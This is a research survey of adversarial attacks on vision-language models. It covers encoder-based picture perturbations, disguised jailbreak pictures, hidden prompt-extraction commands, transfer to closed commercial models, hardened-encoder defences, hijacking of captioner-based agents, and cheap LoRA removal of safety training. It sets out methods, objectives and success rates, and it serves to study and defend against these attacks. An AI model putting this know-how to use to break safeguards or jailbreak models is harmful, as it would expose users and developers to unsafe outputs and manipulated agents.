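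The researchers tested two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, on eight kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as violence, self-harm and harassment. For each kind, they made eight altered pictures and wrote two generic prompts. They ran every combination 25 times on each model, for a total of 6,400 queries. They also compared four kinds of target embedding. The first came from a written description passed through CLIP's text encoder. The other three came from pictures: one of written words, one of the subject itself, and one with both.

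| Target | Success on LLaVA | Success on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of the subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Text targets failed almost completely, even though OpenAI trained CLIP to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. Picture and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of that space, an effect known as the modality gap. An altered picture whose embedding approaches a text target therefore ends up far from where real pictures lie. The language model learned to interpret the embeddings of real pictures, and the researchers speculate that it may be unable to interpret this one.

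The researchers describe the scoring inconsistently. In the main text, they say that three volunteers judged the outputs without knowing the inputs and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In an appendix, they say that they did all the labelling themselves. Knowing the expected result could have influenced their judgements, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 1% and 87%. Automatic scoring also shows a large difference. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, the average toxicity score from the Perspective service was 2.3 for text targets and 46.7 for the combined ones.

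The researchers point out that LLaMA-Adapter V2 understands pictures less well than LLaVA, so it more often misses what the attacker has hidden. Its lower attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that it is safer. An attack through the encoder works only if the model can use what the encoder provides, so a better model may be easier to attack this way.

Preparing a picture typically took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor rented through Google's Colab service. The researchers give no numerical limit on how much the pictures could change, and they let the optimisation start from random noise, a white background or an ordinary photograph. Their results therefore show that a picture can hide its subject, but not how small the change can be.

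*Jailbreak in pieces* also covers attacks in which the user is the victim. A third party supplies an altered picture, for example on a website or in an email attachment, and the user makes an ordinary request, such as for a cover letter or a message about groceries. The attack succeeds if the model does the task but includes the attacker's hidden content in the answer. Over 1,350 queries with picture targets, the combined targets had the highest success rates, at 81% on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

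Hidden commands were much less reliable. The researchers matched altered pictures to pictures of written instructions and asked the model to read the text. At its normal level of randomness, LLaVA followed an instruction to talk like a pirate 12% of the time and never revealed its initial prompt when the hidden text told it to. With randomness turned down, it talked like a pirate 62% of the time and revealed its prompt 3% of the time. As described above, an altered picture can't be expected to do more than its target, and the researchers note that even the undisguised target often fails because these models learned to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them.

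The same limit suggests a defence that doesn't require changing the encoder. If safety training taught a language model to refuse requests that show the dangerous subject in a picture, the model should also refuse a disguised picture with the same embedding. Both tested models date from 2023, and the attack's success rates against them are poor evidence about a model with that kind of training.

### Wrong answers

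In three later studies, attacks make a model misdescribe a picture or answer questions about it incorrectly. None of the studies tests whether a model gives help it was trained to refuse. Wrong answers can be dangerous, for instance in a vehicle that relies on the model to recognise obstacles, but these results don't show that access to the encoder defeats safety training.

The attacker's problem is simplest when any wrong answer will do. There is no target embedding, so the attacker just pushes the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it started. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called VT-Attack, which has three parts. The first pushes the vector for each patch of the picture away from its original value. Patches that show the same object tend to have similar vectors, which form clusters, and the second part pushes the vectors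 away from the centres of their original clusters. The third makes the picture's overall embedding less like that of its caption, which requires a caption and CLIP's text encoder as well as the image encoder.

Researchers tested VT-Attack on eight open models, using 1,000 photographs with pixel values changed by up to eight levels. For one model, Otter, they checked the answers by hand, using ten prompts for each of three tasks. VT-Attack produced wrong answers for 91% of short captions, 72% of general questions and 83% of detailed descriptions. An older attack through the whole model reached 81% on captions, but only 14% on questions and 17% on descriptions. Tiny random noise, used as a control, gave error rates of 9% to 13%, so outside captioning the older attack was barely better than noise. Without the caption and the text encoder, VT-Attack still scored 90%, 72% and 81%, so the image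 encoder alone was enough for nearly all of the effect.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the text encoder and examines which of the image encoder's outputs an attacker should disturb. CLIP produces a summary vector for the whole picture and a vector for each patch, and models such as LLaVA use the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, disturbing the summary vector affects the language model's input at most about 3/√n times as much as disturbing the patch vectors directly, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, the limit is about 19%.

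Their results were consistent with this. They scored captions with CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with human ones and can exceed 100. With changes of up to four levels, LLaVA-1.5's score on the COCO photograph collection fell from 115.5 to 25.5 when they attacked the summary vector, and to 7.1 when they attacked the patches. Someone judging whether a public encoder matches the one in a closed system therefore has to compare the vectors that the language model receives, not just the summary vectors.

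Mei and colleagues also proved that a disturbance always survives a linear projector, provided that the projector doesn't flatten any direction to zero. If W is the projector's matrix and σ its smallest singular value (the least it stretches any input), then:

change in the language model's input ≥ σ × change in the embedding

This guarantees that the language model receives something different, but only experiments can show whether it answers wrongly. The damage varied by task. Averaged over three open models at the four-level limit, caption scores on COCO fell by 94.5%. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, and by 45.2% on the more general questions of VQAv2. Mei and colleagues found that the models attended more to the words of the question, and less to the picture, when answering questions than when writing captions. Some general questions may also be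 easy to guess without a picture.

Attacks using the full model still did more damage but took longer. On LLaVA-1.5, the strongest of them reduced the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero, while VEAttack reduced them to 7.1 and 10.1. Mei and colleagues estimate that the stronger attack would need 41.9 hours to process COCO, about five times the 8.5 hours for VEAttack. (Their headline figure of an eightfold time saving comes from a faster run of VEAttack that allowed changes of up to eight levels.) An attacker who only wants to break a model's vision would therefore gain little from having the rest of its weights.

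Making a model give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) compared the two goals on four open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, which gives the example of a model describing a picture of a tank as an ambulance. They paired 1,000 photographs at random with 1,000 targets and, using only the encoder, altered each photograph so that its embedding would match its target's. A small language model then judged whether each new description fitted the target.

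| Model | Chosen description, tightest limit | Chosen description, loosest limit | Any wrong description, tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41% | 46% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26% | 30% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 25% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 2% | 93.0% |

Random pairs make this a demanding test, because the attacker may have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. An attacker who could choose the starting picture might do better. But the limits are generous. The tightest, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, allows changes of about 13 levels out of 255, and the loosest allows 51, which would probably be visible in many photographs. Zini and colleagues also report no control with unaltered or noisy pictures, so some of the wrong descriptions may be ordinary variation that the judging model counted as a difference. This can hardly explain rates above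 90%, though.

Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions were as easy to spoil as Qwen's but almost impossible to steer, and this result has no clear explanation. Access to the encoder alone can therefore be much more useful to an attacker with some models than with others.

Attacking through the encoder took little computing power. The encoders had between 125 million and 670 million parameters, or 1.6% to 18% of each model. On Qwen2.5-VL, preparing a picture through the encoder took about 100 seconds, whereas an attempt through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes and failed. The encoder attack used 13–16% of the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor, or at most about 13 gigabytes, which some gaming cards have. The whole-model attack used 44–47%. Attacks through the whole model can succeed, despite this failure. Schlarmann and colleagues succeeded every time with theirs on LLaVA, but they needed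 10,000 steps per picture and found that 500 worked much less well.

### Hardened encoders

The usual defence is to train the encoder on altered pictures until small changes no longer move its embeddings far. Schlarmann and colleagues did this to CLIP with a method called FARE. For each training picture x, it solves:

minimise, over the new encoder's weights, the largest value of ‖E_new(x + δ) − E_old(x)‖² that any permitted δ can produce

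The inner step simulates an attack by searching for the image change that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. The outer step adjusts the new encoder's weights to shrink that distance. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a developer can swap the hardened encoder into a finished model without retraining the projector or the language model. The extra training takes about 0.2% as much compute as training CLIP did.

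With the hardened encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the targeted attack that had succeeded in all 150 attempts failed every time, even with changes of up to four levels. Under an attack meant to cause any error, the average score over two captioning and two question-answering tests rose from 1.0 to 26.3, but on clean pictures it fell from 76.2 to 65.0. A milder version of FARE kept 71.1 on clean pictures but scored 20.1 under attack, and three of the 150 targeted attempts succeeded.

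The defence reduces accuracy much more on some kinds of pictures than on others. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoder on its own to classify pictures, its average accuracy across 13 collections fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, but on one collection of satellite images it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. A developer whose customers upload unusual pictures could therefore lose much more accuracy than the average.

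Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, using 40 harmful prompts and an existing attack that works through the whole model. With the original encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 prompts when the picture was unaltered and to 24 when the attack could change colour values by up to 16 levels. With the hardened encoder, the figures were 13 and 15. Hardening thus prevented most of the extra harmful answers caused by altering the picture, but did not reduce the number given when the picture was unaltered. With changes of up to 64 levels, harmful answers rose to 36 for the original encoder and 23 for the hardened one. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

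Later tests have been less favourable. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE and a similar method, Sim-CLIP, at a higher picture resolution and attacked LLaVA through the whole model with changes of up to eight levels. Their stronger attack used several correct answers as reference points instead of one, then tried again at higher numerical precision on the pictures where it had failed. The table gives average caption scores, with average accuracy on questions in brackets.

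| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean pictures | Simple attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 (54.5%) | 5.1 (12.5%) | 1.1 (0%) |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 (46.4%) | 30.3 (21.8%) | 11.2 (13.1%) |
| FARE | 87.6 (48.5%) | 39.0 (25.9%) | 13.0 (14.2%) |
| Hardened from the start | 96.1 (51.9%) | 64.1 (32.5%) | 41.6 (25.9%) |
| The same, with the rest of the model hardened too | 92.1 (49.4%) | 65.3 (34.0%) | 43.5 (30.2%) |

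FARE lost two thirds of its remaining caption score under a stronger attack. Targeted attacks also largely succeeded again with changes of eight levels, so the earlier result of zero successes held only for smaller changes. A more recent method, AdPO, trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean pictures and reject the outputs that altered pictures cause. It improved on FARE but was similarly limited under the stronger attack.

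The encoder in the last two rows learned from altered pictures throughout its training on a web-scale set of captioned pictures. Its embeddings don't imitate CLIP's, so a developer has to train the projector and adjust the language model to work with it. Malik and colleagues blame the weakness of FARE and Sim-CLIP on the requirement that their embeddings stay close to CLIP's. That is plausible, but the better encoder also had far more training on altered pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement. They also tested a smaller encoder without the requirement, hardened only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. It did worse than FARE under the stronger attack.

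Hardening the rest of the model can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on altered pictures with the original CLIP encoder, its caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the stronger attack was zero. The same kind of training helped a little with a hardened encoder. They also report that jailbreak pictures drew much less toxic text from their hardened models, even though they hadn't trained those models against jailbreaks.

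Malik and colleagues suggest that developers who can't retrain add random noise to each picture before it reaches the encoder. Noise disrupts an altered picture more than an ordinary photograph because the alteration depends on a delicate arrangement of pixels. Adding noise raised the original LLaVA's performance on altered pictures from near zero to levels comparable with the hardened models, even when the pictures were designed to survive random noise. Malik and colleagues caution that the noise doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the whole system and adapts fully to it.

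Keeping a hardened encoder's weights secret may not protect it from an attacker who has a similar encoder. Mei and colleagues prepared attack images on different encoders, allowing changes of up to eight levels, and tested them on a LLaVA model that used FARE, a hardened version of CLIP. Images prepared on the original CLIP lowered the model's caption score only from 102.4 to 100.4, whereas images prepared on FARE itself lowered it to 48.6. Images prepared on TeCoA, an older hardened version of CLIP, lowered it to 25.1. The attack on FARE's own weights was evidently not the strongest one possible, and an attacker without those weights could have done more damage using TeCoA. Images from both hardened encoders also worked on the ordinary LLaVA. FARE's images cut its score from 115.5 to 38.7, and TeCoA's cut it to 22.1. Publishing a hardened encoder can therefore help attackers target systems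 that don't use it.

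## Do encoder attacks reach closed models whose encoder is secret?

Attackers can make closed commercial models misdescribe a picture by preparing it on public encoders, without access to the models' own encoders. In tests from August 2026, this worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model. Keeping an encoder secret therefore gives little protection against attackers who only want a model to misidentify a picture's subject. There is much weaker evidence that such pictures can make closed models break their safety rules.

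A surrogate is a public model that researchers use to prepare an attack on another model. The attack transfers if it also works on the other model.

### Why a public encoder can replace a secret one

Encoders from different developers have a lot in common, because many learn from photographs and captions on the web and they have to recognise the same everyday things. If an attacker changes a photograph of a bicycle until one encoder represents it as a kitchen, another encoder may do the same. But if the changes exploit a peculiarity of the first encoder, they will have no effect on others.

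Attackers reduce this risk by matching the target on several encoders at once:

maximise the average, over all surrogates E, of cos(E(x + δ), E(target picture)), with no colour value changing by more than ε

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate raises only one term of the average, so the optimisation favours changes that work on all the surrogates.

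*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined this with random cropping in a method called M-Attack. At each step, M-Attack cuts out a random part of the picture, between half and all of it, enlarges it to full size and matches the result to the target. This forces the attack to put recognisable details of the target into many regions of the picture. Without cropping, the altered pictures came closest to the target on the surrogates but fooled commercial models least often. A very close match on a surrogate can therefore be a sign of overfitting to that surrogate.

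Attacks succeed much more often when they use several surrogates. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) prepared pictures on three versions of CLIP and succeeded in 44.5% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 76.8% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a single version of CLIP, the rates were 6% and 23%. A third and fourth surrogate may add little, however. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents that have to respect price limits, success on GPT-4o was 13% or 16% with one surrogate, depending on which, 41% with both and 45% with four.

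### Tests on commercial models

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a network on 400 million web pictures to generate the pixel changes directly, so that an attacker needn't run a new optimisation for each picture. They reported that the attack transferred to four commercial systems, but they measured its success only on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For the other two, Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot, they showed selected examples. Their test was also lenient, because the model never had to mention the target unprompted. They gave it the altered picture and a text about the target, asked how relevant the text was, and counted "partially relevant" as a success.

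Li and colleagues set a harder task by asking each commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the target. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted a rating above 0.3 as success. Yuan and colleagues used the same procedure with a threshold of 0.5. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also used this procedure and the 0.5 threshold. Jia and colleagues prepared their pictures on five surrogates. They matched groups of patches as well as whole pictures, and varied brightness and colour during the optimisation so that the result would depend less on any one encoder.

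All four groups allowed colour values to change by up to 16 levels out of 255.

| Test | Counted as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Model calls a text about the target at least partially relevant | Gemini 1.5 Flash 31%, GPT-4o mini 38% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Similarity above 0.3 | GPT-4.5 95%, GPT-4o 95%, o1 94%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% |
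| Yuan and colleagues, May 2026 | Similarity above 0.5 | GPT-5.4 44.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 77% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | Similarity of at least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol 61%, Claude Opus 5 76%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because success rates depend heavily on the bar for success. M-Attack reached 95% on GPT-4o with the bar at 0.3, but only 22% with the bar at 0.8 in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026). That paper's stronger attack scored 18% to 31% at the 0.8 bar on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and two recent Claude models. Li and colleagues also checked descriptions against keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o mentioned at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the pictures and all of them for 13%. An attacker without the encoder can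 usually make the model describe the target's general subject, but seldom the whole scene.

Smaller changes to the picture succeed less often. When Li and colleagues halved the limit on changes to 8 levels, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 82%, and at 4 levels it was 26%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 29% to 5% at 8 levels and 1% at 4 levels.

Results on one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. Claude was the hardest target for M-Attack in 2025. When Yuan and colleagues repeated M-Attack on 2026 models, with a higher success threshold of 0.5, it succeeded in 49% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 and 23% on GPT-5.4. The developers don't publish enough about how their models process images to explain the reversal. Li and colleagues measured a 42% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o, but Jia and colleagues measured less than 1% on each of six newer models, including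 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who tested a secret encoder only against AnyAttack would conclude that it was safe, but Jia and colleagues' own attack succeeded in 70% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 82% on Claude Opus 4.8.

Extra reasoning does little to protect a model from these attacks. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, turning on the reasoning mode changed the attack success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. This makes sense if the encoder has already represented the image as, for example, a kitchen, and the model reasons from that representation.

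All of these tests measure whether a model misdescribes an altered picture. Jia and colleagues, for example, asked every model to describe the picture in no more than 25 words. None of the four groups measured whether an altered picture made a commercial model give help that it would otherwise refuse.

### What weakens a transferred attack

A secret encoder might differ from the public ones in its design, or it might be a public encoder that its developer trained further. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* tests the first possibility on a small scale. An attack prepared on one version of CLIP succeeded in 82% of attempts on that encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP (a close relative), 45% on Google's SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper calls these results preliminary, and some of the encoders may just be easier to attack than others.

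Yuan and colleagues' results on open models suggest that a strong attack can overcome such differences. Pictures prepared only on CLIP succeeded in 78% and 81% of attempts on two Qwen3-VL models, whose encoder Alibaba had trained further from SigLIP-2. Ordinary further training therefore does not reliably protect against misdescription. Mei and colleagues found that hardening protected an encoder against pictures prepared on ordinary CLIP, but not against those prepared on another hardened encoder.

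A closed system may also resize, compress or filter a picture before the encoder receives it, which can weaken the attack. Jia and colleagues tested six such treatments on their altered pictures, using 100 pairs of pictures for each of six commercial models. On average, 85.5% of attacks succeeded without any treatment, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The most effective treatment, a network trained to clean up altered pictures, still let 58.7% of attacks succeed. An attacker who expected a particular filter could also include it in the optimisation.

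### Pictures that break safety rules

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to find pictures that make models comply with harmful requests. They attacked through the whole model, looking for a single picture that works with many requests:

maximise the sum, over all attacked models and requests, of log p(harmful answer | request, picture)

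The researchers studied more than 40 open models, mostly from a collection called Prismatic, which pairs different encoders with different language models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were. Every picture optimised against a single model worked on that model, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on any other. A picture optimised against eight models together worked on all eight, but on none outside the group.

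The attack images failed to transfer even when the attacked model and the new one shared an encoder or a language model. For this kind of attack, an outsider with an exact copy of a closed system's encoder seems hardly better off than one without it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer should be easy. They took four models that started with identical parts and differed only in whether they received extra training data. A picture prepared on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was prepared on. Training a single model for longer also made the picture less effective. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the model scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack. Pictures prepared on a group of eight very similar models did work almost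 perfectly on a ninth.

Some developers train the projector alone first and then together with the language model, while others do everything in one stage. In one exception, a picture prepared on a one-stage model didn't transfer to its two-stage version, even though both had started from identical parts. Even a picture prepared on the group of eight similar models failed to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

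They note that a more sophisticated optimisation might find transferable image jailbreaks. But *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a separate team, Rando and colleagues, also failed to transfer image jailbreaks in 2024.

### How both sets of results can hold

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal values. Suppose one network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network stores a rotated version of this vector and undoes the rotation in its final step. Both networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

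Now suppose that an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal values. The outputs change by:

first network: w · δ

second network: w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between them

If Q is random, the effect on the second network is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker. For the strongest attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is roughly √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of values in the internal vector, or about 1.8% when H = 2,048.

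Gupta and colleagues suggest that text is the real input of a language model, while the vectors from a picture act more like a direct change to its internal values. To test this, they developed text jailbreaks on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher on models with the same language model as the attacked pair. Jailbreak pictures also transferred, but only between models whose vectors after the projector were arranged very similarly.

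This doesn't by itself explain why misdescription transfers, since that attack also passes through the encoder and projector. It probably transfers because the new encoder only has to recognise a kitchen, and the new model's own projector then converts this into the form its language model was trained to interpret. A jailbreak picture has to produce vectors with an unusual effect on one particular language model, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on another.

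However, the two lines of research also differ in method. Li and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change and used random crops. Schaeffer and colleagues let the optimisation choose the pixels freely, which they suspect led to solutions specific to the attacked models. Nobody has varied the goal while keeping the method fixed, so the explanation based on goals is plausible but unconfirmed.

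*Jailbreak in pieces* is an intermediate case because its disguised pictures could probably transfer to a closed model, but the model might still refuse the request.

### An open captioner inside a closed agent

An attacker doesn't need a surrogate if the developer has put a public component in front of the secret model. Some AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on websites, use a separate model to caption each picture, and the main language model reads the captions.

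In 2024, Chen Henry Wu and colleagues attacked such agents in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They assumed that the attacker controlled one picture on a website, such as a product photo, and wanted the agent to act against its user's wishes. Because the captioner's weights were public, they could alter the picture until the captioner wrote the text they wanted. The first version of the paper reported that this made an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4V pursue the attacker's goal in 75% of attempts. With the captioner removed, an attack using a group of CLIP encoders as surrogates succeeded in 21% of attempts, or 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions. In the later version, with 200 tasks, the highest success rate was 67%.

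The difference between 75% and 21% overstates how much an exact copy helps the attacker, because the researchers changed the system as well as the attacker's access. A captioner writes text, so an attacker with its weights can control the wording, which an encoder's weights don't allow. Still, keeping GPT-4V's weights secret did not protect the agent from false captions.

### Siblings as surrogates

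A developer may keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller one from the same family. If both models use the same encoder, outsiders have the exact encoder and don't need a surrogate. If the encoders differ, they were still likely trained on similar data, which might make the smaller model's encoder a better surrogate than one from an unrelated model.

There is little direct evidence on whether siblings help. Schaeffer and colleagues' success with eight very similar models suggests that siblings could help with jailbreak pictures, but those models were far more alike than a small and a large commercial model would be. Jia and colleagues used InternVL3-1B as one of five surrogates and its much larger sibling, InternVL3-78B, as one of the targets. Their own attack succeeded in 87% of attempts on the sibling and 82% on the unrelated Qwen2.5-VL-72B. M-Attack, run with the same surrogates,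 did worst on the sibling, at 44%. Jia and colleagues didn't remove InternVL3-1B from the group to measure what it contributed.

Google publishes its Gemma models, which are based on the same research as its closed Gemini models. Yuan and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B only as a target, and their altered pictures succeeded in 28% of attempts on it and 51% on Gemini 3 Flash. The 28% may itself be inflated, because four older attacks that scored at most 2% on every other model scored 9% to 16% on Gemma, so the judge may often have rated Gemma's descriptions as similar by chance. The two models evidently respond differently to the same pictures, which is a weak reason to doubt that Gemma would be a particularly good surrogate for Gemini.

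The question matters for policy because Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every developer of a frontier model to publish a small sibling, or "analog", within three months of releasing the large model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters and be trained on the same data. They argue that safety methods developed on small models carry over to large ones. In one of their examples, researchers found an internal change that switched off a hidden malicious behaviour in a small model, then translated it for larger models, where the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of trials to under 5%.

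An attacker might hope to use the same similarity, but translating the change required a map between the two models' internal values, which an outsider can't fit to a closed model. A shared image encoder would be a more immediate problem, because a developer that reused its closed model's encoder in the analog to save money would be publishing an exact copy. The analog of a 235-billion-parameter model would have between 1.2 and 11.8 billion parameters, easily enough to include a 400-million-parameter encoder. Upadhyay and colleagues require a security evaluation before release, including a check that the analog doesn't help people develop jailbreaks, but they don't mention shared components.

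### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how much keeping the encoder secret protects a system, a researcher would attack the system twice, once using its true encoder and once using the best public surrogates. Both attacks would need the same images, targets, limit on pixel changes and threshold for success. The access gain is the success rate with the true encoder minus the success rate with the surrogates.

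Comparing results from different papers can be badly misleading. Zini and colleagues had the true encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and got the model to produce their chosen description in 9% of attempts, with changes of about 13 levels. Jia and colleagues did not use the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they succeeded on that model in 82% of attempts, with changes of 16 levels. Having an exact copy of the encoder can't really be worse than having a substitute. The results differ because Jia and colleagues had a much better method and the two teams judged success differently.

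Most tests that include a true encoder vary the target model when they should vary the surrogate, the model used to prepare the attack. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* does this. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) likewise prepares its encoder attacks on one version of CLIP, then tries them on models that use that encoder, such as LLaVA, and on others that don't, such as Kimi-VL. Differences in the results may come from the targets' language models or image processing as well as their encoders.

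Mei and colleagues came closer, because they attacked the same LLaVA model with pictures prepared on several encoders. Pictures prepared on LLaVA's own encoder did more damage, with smaller changes, than those prepared on either hardened substitute. But LLaVA is a small open model, and the attack aimed only to cause errors.

How much an attacker could gain from having a current commercial model's true encoder depends on the attacker's goal. Jia and colleagues already succeed on Gemini 3.7 Flash in 81% of attempts, so the true encoder could add at most 19 percentage points there, and at most 39 on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who needs a close match has more to gain, since surrogates reached only 18% on GPT-5.4 with the similarity threshold at 0.8. An attacker who can change the picture only slightly also has more to gain.

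Nobody appears to have published a fair comparison, on a frontier system, between attacks that use the model's true encoder and attacks that use surrogates. For closed models, only the developer has the true encoder, so outsiders would need the developer's help. They could make the comparison themselves on Kimi K2.5, a large model from Moonshot AI with downloadable weights. Yuan and colleagues have already attacked it using CLIP surrogates, with a success rate of 69%, so someone would only have to repeat their attack with Kimi's own encoder.

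## What can an adapter do, and what does it need?

An adapter can remove a language model's refusals, let an image generator produce a particular person's face, or add a behaviour that appears only when someone uses a secret phrase. It needs the base model to do any of this. In the formula for a LoRA layer, h = W₀x + BAx, the adapter supplies only BAx, so a person who has the adapter but not the base model can't compute the output.

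An attacker who can read an image encoder's weights can use them to work out how to alter a picture. Reading someone else's adapter is seldom as useful. The danger of adapters comes mostly from people who create or distribute them, and it depends on whether the base model is public, available only through a fine-tuning service, or secret.

### A public base model

Meta put a lot of effort into safety training Llama 2-Chat, a family of downloadable language models, before releasing it in 2023. Within months, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone this training with a form of LoRA, using a single graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks. It also kept its general abilities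 on two others; an adapter that damaged them would be of little use to an attacker. The same approach worked on two smaller Llama models and on Mixtral, from a different company.

The cost soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 45 minutes on one processor and cost under $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took 30 minutes on a processor that Google offers for free.

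Only one person has to do this work. The result fits in a "jailbreak adapter" of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with the same Llama model can add to their copy. They need enough hardware to run the model, but no training data or knowledge of fine-tuning.

When the base model is public, keeping a particular jailbreak adapter off the internet does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can make another for a few dollars. It may still stop people who couldn't make their own. The decision whether to publish the base model matters more, and Lermen and colleagues argue that developers should test what fine-tuning can do before they decide.

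Training a small adapter can weaken a model's safety training more than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on two sizes of LLaVA, using the same data. Attacks succeeded more often on the LoRA versions than on the fully fine-tuned versions, although both were about equally helpful. The data included a few harmful examples, and LoRA may learn more from a small number of examples. When the researchers removed the harmful examples, the two methods gave similar results. The number of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to the effect on safety, as is the compute counted under the EU's one-third rule.

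These measurements are two to three years old, but the problem remains. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compressing an open model can weaken its protections without affecting its task performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

### A base model behind a fine-tuning service

In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains on them, stores the result and uses it to answer the customer's queries. If the developer uses LoRA, the customer influences the matrices B and A through the examples but never sees them. The customer's write access is narrower than that of someone with their own copy of the model, who can also choose the training method and objective.

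Meta's framework nevertheless groups these customers with people who have downloaded the weights, but the developer keeps several controls that it would lose by publishing the weights. It can reject training examples, test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it, screen the model's answers with a classifier, and delete the adapter.

Rejecting harmful training examples may not be enough to preserve a model's safety. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* reports that retraining LLaVA-1.5 without the unsafe examples recovered only part of the lost safety. A customer with innocent data might therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, and a malicious customer could upload data that looks innocent.

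The developer can also correct the adapter after training. *Safe LoRA* (2024) does this by projecting the adapter's update, in selected layers, onto the directions in which safety training had changed the model. Fine-tuning on a deliberately harmful dataset raised a model's harmfulness score to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The correction lowered the score to 0.003 below its level before fine-tuning. It only slightly reduced performance on a legitimate task, summarising conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Rouge-1 score, which measures overlap with human summaries, from 34% to about 50%, and the corrected adapter reached 49%.

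A fine-tuning service can apply such a correction to every customer's adapter and run the classifier on the model's answers, but someone with their own copy of the weights can leave out both. Even if a customer of the service trains away the model's refusals, the answers still have to pass the classifier, which the customer can't change.

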